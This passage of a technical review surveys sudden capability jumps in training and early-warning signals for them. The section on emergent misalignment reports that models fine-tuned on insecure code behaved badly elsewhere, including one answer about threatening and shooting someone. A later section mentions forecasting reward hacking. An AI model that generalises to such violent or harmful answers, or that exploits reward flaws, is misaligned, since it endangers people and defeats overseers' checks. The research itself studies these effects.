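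Of 210 runs, 138 learned no rule, 53 learned all nine, and only 19 learned some but not all. When a timely switch made up 1 in 23 of the relevant decisions in the pretraining games, 21 of 30 runs learned more than half the rules, compared with none of 90 when it made up 1 in 232 or fewer. Reinforcement learning then made the switch even rarer, because it kept rewarding the key.

One number, calculated before RL begins, predicted the share of runs that would take off. If qᵢ is the probability that a single attempt at problem i switches in time and wins, the expected number of successful groups is

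D = Σᵢ (1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ),

where the sum covers every group in the run. About 10% of runs took off when D was 10, half when it was 35, and 90% when it was 80.

The formula counts groups because a second success in the same group adds little. With a budget of 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. That budget allows only 400 groups of 256, and the rule has changed in about 5% of problems, so the hammer can succeed in only about 20 groups. Showing the same 400 problems eight times raises this maximum to about 160, and all 10 of those runs took off.

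For models that had seen the switch in 1 of 232 decisions, the count also correctly predicted the effect of a budget four or eight times larger: 15.1 of 20 runs were expected to take off, and 15 did. RL had seemed unable to discover the switch only because the budget was too small. Of 30 runs that had not taken off, 21 did so when training continued. Some apparent failures therefore only needed more training, as in the earlier example of ten runs.

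The learned skill also generalised. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules during RL, yet the probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues think the rules share one mechanism, "after the usual tool fails, try the other", which every success strengthens, but they have not looked inside the models to check. The model had also seen tool switches on every rule during pretraining, because the players in those games eventually switched, though usually too late.

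This is a toy experiment, with models of at most 85 million weights, a vocabulary of 108 words, one kind of decision and one family of RL methods. Counting groups predicted take-off better than counting attempts or problems across all twelve changes to the training recipe and model size, but the figure of 35 groups is specific to this setup. With a lower learning rate, for example, a run needed two to three times as many. The researchers could not test the count on a language model with 7 billion weights, because that model won only 60% of even the ordinary games. They also report how runs ended but not how suddenly each one changed, so the all-or-nothing results do not prove a jump during training.

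### Gaps between difficulty levels

Real training sets mix easy and hard problems, and practice on the easy ones can bring the hard ones within reach. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, worked out when this helps. In their theory, a one-layer transformer has to apply L operations in a row and earns a reward only if the final result is right. It already knows every single operation and has to learn where to attend at each step. Let Δ measure how reliably it gets a single step right, from 0 for guessing to 1. The pull that problems of length L exert towards better attention is then proportional to

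Δᴸ(1 − Δ).

The first factor is roughly the chance of getting every step right, and the second shrinks as the model has fewer mistakes left to correct.

| Step reliability Δ | Pull from 5-step problems | Pull from 15-step problems | Pull from 35-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | 0.00000000001 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0025 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0070 |

At first, the model learns only from the short problems. As this makes it more reliable, it starts to learn from longer ones. The table uses one Δ for all lengths for simplicity, but in the theory a long problem has a lower Δ than a short one at the same point in training, because the model spreads its attention over more positions. If the next problems are much longer, the model has almost nothing left to learn from the short ones by the time the longer ones become learnable, so it improves very slowly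 along a plateau before a rapid rise. If the lengths are close together, the model starts learning from each new length while it is still learning from the previous one. Supervised training on every intermediate step avoids the initial barrier, because the model gets feedback on each step separately.

Huang and colleagues tested this in a small network. When the training problems had 5, 15 or 45 steps, improvement at each length carried over to the next. With only 5-step and 35-step problems, success on the 35-step problems stayed near zero throughout, even though the first mixture had included longer ones.

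They also trained two Qwen models to multiply numbers of equal length. The comparison is cleaner for the model with 1.5 billion weights, because the hardest problems in both of its training sets had 9 digits. When the training set included every length from 3 to 9 digits, the model learned the lengths in order of difficulty and made some progress on 9-digit problems. When the training set included only 3, 6 and 9 digits, accuracy on 9-digit problems stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps, even though the model saw them more than twice as often.

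These tests support the claim that gaps cause plateaus, but the predicted jump never appeared at the hardest level. A model that could not learn that level at all would have produced the same flat line. The theory also equates difficulty with length. In Sun and colleagues' curriculum, two families of similar difficulty had opposite effects on the target puzzles, so a series of small steps helps only if the steps exercise the same skill.

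In separate runs, each using numbers of a single length, the 4-billion-weight model learned to multiply 4-, 5- and 6-digit numbers. The skill extended to numbers with up to 9 digits, but accuracy dropped sharply on much longer ones.

### When a narrow lesson generalises too widely

In all these cases, the model generalised less than researchers hoped. Fine-tuning can also make a model generalise more than they want. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code, and it began to behave badly in ways unrelated to programming. They call this emergent misalignment.

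In one example from their replication, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*) asked a model to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version fine-tuned on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version fine-tuned on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting.

In the original experiments, about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had selected for their interesting results. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect is still a striking case of out-of-distribution generalisation, because the questions have no surface similarity to the training data.

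One proposed explanation resembles the circuit efficiency explanation of grokking. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises work which found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad behaviour converge on a similar internal representation of misalignment. According to this work, behaving badly everywhere is a more stable solution than behaving badly only in code, and reaches a lower loss. If so, training favours the general solution, as it does in grokking, but here that solution is harmful.

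### The evidence for a phase transition

*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) calls phase transitions in this kind of fine-tuning an established phenomenon and cites two studies. Turner and colleagues (2025) found that models learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. Arnold and Lörch (2025) used order parameters from physics and found that behaviour changed well after the size of the gradient peaked. Schreiber and Goldstein add that, in Arnold and Lörch's analysis, changes in alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and came after changes in style and persona.

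Turner and colleagues made the change easy to follow by training very little of the model. They kept the original weights fixed and added a correction to one weight matrix, the product of a single column and a single row of numbers. Such a correction can push the hidden state in only one direction. To find the moment when that direction turns, researchers compare the trained vector v at three points:

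cos(vₜ₊₅ − vₜ, vₜ₋₅ − vₜ).

The value is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle and +1 if it reverses. A brief peak in this value marks a turn.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. The model became misaligned and the vector turned once, at about step 200, but the turn did not coincide with the change in behaviour. Later rounds of training showed many peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming better or worse. They conclude that the turn is not a reliable marker of misalignment.

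They compared the turn in the one-direction correction with misalignment scores from a different run, which trained a much larger correction. They also tested only one type of model in detail. Their result therefore supports the claim that the marker is fragile more strongly than the claim that Turner and colleagues' transition was not real.

Rao and colleagues also found that misaligned models at first seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good advice, and then resisted further attempts to misalign them. But the good answers in the training set were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign a recovered model again, so much of the apparent recovery had come from this superficial difference in length.

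Following the earlier work, Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if another language model scored its alignment below 30 out of 100. Like other cutoffs, this one could also make a gradual change look sudden.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment increased logarithmically as the loss on the narrow training data fell in most of their experiments. Changing the learning rate schedule did not produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. This is evidence against a transition to misalignment that is separate from learning the task and that training could avoid. Misalignment could still rise rapidly over training steps, because the loss itself sometimes fell very quickly.

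Schreiber and Goldstein carried out the broadest replication. They compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with copies fine-tuned on secure code, because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less well behaved. The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Of 12 open models, only two showed it with both seeds tested, and each of these had more than 200 billion weights. Three more showed it with one seed but not the other, so for many models a single run is not enough to tell whether the effect exists.

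They also saved checkpoints during the 40 steps of fine-tuning. On average, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion weights, alignment hardly changed until step 8 and then fell sharply. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping earlier would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill.

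This order of events fits Arnold and Lörch's finding that alignment changes last. But the onset is the first checkpoint at which the difference from the secure-code model is statistically significant, so a real but small difference could have existed earlier. About eight checkpoints per run are also too few to tell whether the deterioration took one step or five. The timing also varied between two seeds of the same 235-billion-weight model, with the last safe checkpoint at step 24 for one and step 12 for the other.

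## Forecasts of a jump before it happens

The count of successful groups predicted what share of reinforcement learning runs would take off. It is harder to predict a jump in one particular run while its performance is still flat. Studies that report early-warning signals make claims of very different strength:

- In hindsight, a signal changed before the jump. The researcher looks back over finished runs, often knowing which circuit formed. Restricted and excluded loss are signals of this kind, and so far the LLC is too.
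- An alarm went off before the jump in new runs, at a threshold that the researcher had fixed beforehand.
- A forecast made from small models came true in a larger one.

As with the stages read from the LLC, a researcher who checks enough measures will find one that changed early enough before the jump, so a claim made in hindsight is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted it.

### Lead time and false alarms

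The lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the jump, so it depends on how the researcher defines both. Xu trained networks to track how deeply brackets are nested. For one seed, the alarm came at step 200. The lead time is 400 steps if the jump is defined as the first time accuracy reaches 95%, but 2,700 if accuracy has to stay at 98% or above for three checks in a row.

A false alarm is an alarm with no jump after it. Only runs that never jump can reveal how common these are. The counts in this table are invented:

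| | Runs that jumped | Runs that never jumped |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 36 | 24 |
| No alarm | 4 | 36 |

Of the 60 alarms in the table, 24 were false. A study of only the 40 runs that jumped would miss these false alarms and find that the alarm worked in 90% of the runs. If jumps were rarer, say 20 in 1,000 runs, an alarm with the same error rates would give 18 correct alarms and 392 false ones, so only about 4% of alarms would be correct.

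How much false alarms matter depends on their consequences. Barez and colleagues describe how Biderman and colleagues (2023) forecast whether a language model will memorise a particular text. Biderman and colleagues prioritise avoiding misses, because a miss means training a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm wastes only a trial run that takes little compute.

A test should also compare runs that jump with runs that don't, using many seeds and identical settings. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) compares the strengths of the main directions in recent weight updates. It reports that changes in the gap between these strengths preceded grokking in 24 of 24 runs with weight decay and 1 of 24 without. A signal that merely detected weight decay would give a similar result. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) takes a step towards a better test by measuring how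 often a transformer with about 12,000 weights groks across seeds. Even with identical settings, a run that did not jump might have done so with longer training.

### Curvature of the loss landscape

Xu's alarm for the bracket task uses the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of two gradient steps matters:

1. Choose two random batches of training examples, A and B.
2. Starting from the current weights, take a step on A and then one on B. Call the result θ_AB.
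3. Return to the same starting weights and take the steps in the opposite order, which gives θ_BA.
4. Divide the distance between the two results by the product of the lengths of the two steps: D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ ‖ηg_B‖), where η is the step size and g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting weights.

If the gradients don't change as the weights move, the order makes no difference and D is zero. A large D means the loss surface is strongly curved. The alarm goes off when the median of five measurements exceeds both 20 and ten times its value early in training.

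Xu took these thresholds from earlier work on modular arithmetic, so the bracket and SCAN runs tested them on new tasks. On SCAN, the alarm went off 800 to 112,000 steps before grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked, and never went off in the other. On the bracket task, it went off before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked.

However, the alarm is of little use for predicting when the jump will come. On SCAN, it always went off between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came anywhere between steps 1,700 and 115,000. Of two bracket runs with the same learning rate, one had its alarm at step 1,000 and grokked at step 44,000, and the other had its alarm at step 13,500 and grokked at step 29,000.

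Xu found that the signal's lead time on SCAN grows as the grokking step raised to the power 1.18, and concludes that the signal is most useful when training is slow. But a signal that always appeared at step 1,000 would give a similar exponent. Its lead time would be 1,000 steps for a run that groks at step 2,000 and 99,000 steps for one that groks at step 100,000, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.17.

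The evidence on false alarms is also thin. Xu reports no false positives in six runs without weight decay, but this means that none of the runs grokked, not that the alarm never went off. In the earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in runs that did not grok, well above the tenfold threshold.

### Distances between and within classes

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, looks at the network's last hidden state before the output. In modular arithmetic, all the pairs of numbers with the same answer form a class. The signal is

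(average squared distance between class centres) / (average squared distance of examples from their own class centre).

The measure rises as the classes separate. Golwala used one seed to choose the threshold for an alarm, 2.5 times the value at step 3,000, and then kept it fixed. In eight new runs on multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before held-out accuracy passed 95%, with an average lead of 950 steps. All eight runs grokked, so the test could not reveal any false alarms.

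The signal uses held-out examples and their correct answers, so anyone who can compute it can also compute held-out accuracy. In five further runs, Golwala measured accuracy 200 steps after the alarm and found values from 7% to 99%, whereas guessing gives about 1%. Accuracy was already rising by then, so a simple alarm at 5% accuracy might have given nearly as much warning. The jump came 200 to 2,000 steps after the alarm in these runs.

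With more training data, the alarm gave no advance warning. It came 500 steps after the jump when the training set held 40% of the pairs, and at the same time as the jump with 50%. Golwala attributes this to the classes separating and the network generalising at almost the same time when data are plentiful. But these networks jumped at about steps 3,000 and 3,100, and the alarm needs a baseline from step 3,000, so it could hardly have come earlier.

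Golwala also changed the learning rate or weight decay when the alarm went off. Raising either made grokking come sooner on average, and lowering either delayed or prevented it. The same changes might have had similar effects at other times, so this does not show that the alarm marks a special moment.

### Synchronised frequencies and a retracted inference

The synchronisation measure that Truong cites comes from Sivasankar's *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization* (2026). In all nine configurations of modular addition, the network's frequencies synchronised before grokking, by an average of 1,722 steps.

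A revised version, *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026), withdraws the conclusion that such a lead is enough to show that the measure has detected a circuit. In all 179 runs that grokked, the network had memorised its training set beforehand. In every task, memorisation also came earlier, on average, than synchronisation, so training accuracy would be the better warning if lead time were the only criterion.

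The step at which a run synchronised also did not help predict when it would jump. In eight of nine tasks, the delay between synchronisation and grokking varied more across seeds than the grokking step itself. Always predicting the task's average grokking step would therefore have been more accurate than adding a fixed delay to the synchronisation step.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tries to predict the time remaining before grokking from spectral entropy, which is low when a few directions dominate. The entropy fell below 0.609 before grokking with all ten seeds, though the paper's 95% confidence interval for how often this happens extends down to 69%. The forecasts came 12,370 steps ahead on average and had a mean error of 4.1%, but their 95% interval was ±6,000 steps, so a forecast of 12,370 more steps could mean anything from about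 6,400 to 18,400.

### Fine-tuning small models to forecast larger ones

None of these signals helps before a run has started. A developer may want to know whether a planned model will have an ability that all existing models lack. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) addresses this question by fine-tuning the existing models on the task.

Suppose every available model scores at chance on school mathematics problems when its prompt contains only a few worked examples. After fine-tuning on many such problems, some of the stronger models score above chance, and with more fine-tuning data, weaker models do too. The researchers fit a formula, which they call an emergence law, to how the model strength needed to score above chance changes with the amount of data. They then extrapolate it back to prompting alone to estimate how strong a future model must be to succeed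 without fine-tuning.

According to Barez and colleagues, the method can predict whether an ability will have appeared in models trained with up to four times as much compute. This is a modest increase, since training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens, and doubling both would take about four times the compute.

The forecast concerns which model will have the ability, not the training step at which it will appear, so the ability may develop gradually during training. The forecast also depends on the assumption that fine-tuning and prompting draw on the same ability. If a small model learned a shortcut specific to the fine-tuning problems, extrapolating from its results could predict an ability that larger models do not have when prompted.

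### A rate law for the arrival of a capability

The boldest claim comes from Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, who says that a capability's arrival can be dated while the capability itself is still at baseline. Dong compares the formation of a circuit to the formation of a crystal, which needs several parts to line up at once. The rate of formation is

J = N × ν × σ(c) × e^(−βK) − D,

where N is the number of places where the circuit could form, ν is how often training "tries", K is the number of parts still missing and β is the cost of each part. σ(c) depends on the share c of relevant data, and D is the rate at which training destroys partly built circuits.

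Dong predicts when induction heads will form from when the previous-token head forms, which happens earlier. If most factors affecting the timing are the same for both, those factors cancel, and the ratio of the average induction time to the average previous-token time is e^β. Dong estimated this ratio as 1.241 from five Pythia models and then kept it fixed. For example, if the previous-token score crosses 0.5 at step 1,000, the induction score should cross 0.5 at about step 1,241.

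The frozen ratio predicted the date in six other Pythia models with a median error of 5%, and all six predictions fell within the 25% margin set in advance. In OLMo-1B, which has a different architecture and training data, the measured ratio was 1.244. As a control, Dong tried 200 random heads in place of the previous-token head, and the error was 42.5%.

This is a proper test because the constants were frozen, but the 5% figure should be treated with caution. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so any date in that range is interpolated, and at the available checkpoints both heads might seem to appear at once. Another version of the forecast avoids this problem by using only one attention score from step 512, when induction is still at baseline in every model, and its median error was 12.8%. Five of the six test models were versions of Pythia trained on deduplicated text,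 so a tougher comparison than random heads would be to predict the same date as in the original model of the same size.

The clock's accuracy also fits the theory imperfectly, because the theory treats waiting times as memoryless, like the time until a radioactive atom decays. Such times vary so much that only about 4% fall within 5% of their average. Dong reports that successive stages of a run tend to speed up or slow down together, which would make their ratio steadier. Even so, the result is better evidence of a regular order in Pythia's training than of the crystal analogy.

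Dong's experiments with the training data include runs that never jump. In a 70-million-weight model, induction never formed in 12 runs where repeated passages made up 26% of the data or less, but it formed in 4 of 5 runs at 28%. After 3,600 steps on plain text, switching to data with enough repetition no longer produced induction within the next 4,400 steps. The previous-token head had kept growing throughout the wait, so a forecast based on its growth alone would have been a false alarm.

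### How far the retrospective objection holds

Nearly all the evidence that internal changes can give early warning is retrospective, according to a survey by Barez and colleagues. Researchers analyse a finished mechanism, derive a measure from it and apply that measure to saved checkpoints. Barez and colleagues therefore call for forecasts made before the outcome is known.

Three of the signals above go part of the way:

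| Signal | Origin of the threshold or constant | New runs tested | Runs that never jumped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commutator defect (Xu) | Earlier work on modular arithmetic | SCAN and bracket tasks | Some, but without a count of false alarms |
| Class distances (Golwala) | One seed set aside | Eight seeds, plus runs on other tasks | None in the eight-seed test |
| Head-timing ratio (Dong) | Five Pythia models | Six other Pythia models and OLMo-1B | None in the timing test |

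The objection therefore needs to be qualified for these studies, most clearly for Dong's. But Dong's timing forecasts cover only induction and were made years after the models had finished training. A stricter test would be to publish forecasts while runs are still in progress and report every forecast, including those for runs that fail.

Other forecasts suggest a way to report false alarms. Barez and colleagues cite a model that predicts reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) from measurements during training, with an AUC of 0.82. Given one case where reward hacking followed and one where it did not, the model assigns the first a higher risk 82% of the time. Unlike a lead time, this score gets worse if the model also assigns a high risk when no reward hacking follows.

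### Forecasting success on unfamiliar problems

Xu's and Golwala's signals forecast a jump on held-out examples, and this includes Xu's randomly divided SCAN commands.

Dong's forecast comes closest to an out-of-distribution test, because the induction score uses repeated sequences of random tokens, which are unlike ordinary text. But the score measures where a head attends, and abilities that build on induction can appear much later or not at all. In a task where the model had to infer labels from examples in its prompt, models with 410 million and 1 billion weights took about five times as long to succeed as to develop induction. The 70-million-weight model had still not succeeded after 143,000 steps.

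A signal that predicts the jump may not predict OOD success. The "fake grokking" reported by He and colleagues showed that accuracy can rise late without the expected reasoning path. A signal could therefore predict the accuracy curve perfectly without indicating whether that path had formed.

Qin and colleagues found that, with some data mixtures, the random seed determined whether a model learned the linear or the hierarchical rule for forming English questions. A direct test could use these mixtures. A useful signal would have to distinguish the two kinds of run before their out-of-distribution accuracy diverged.
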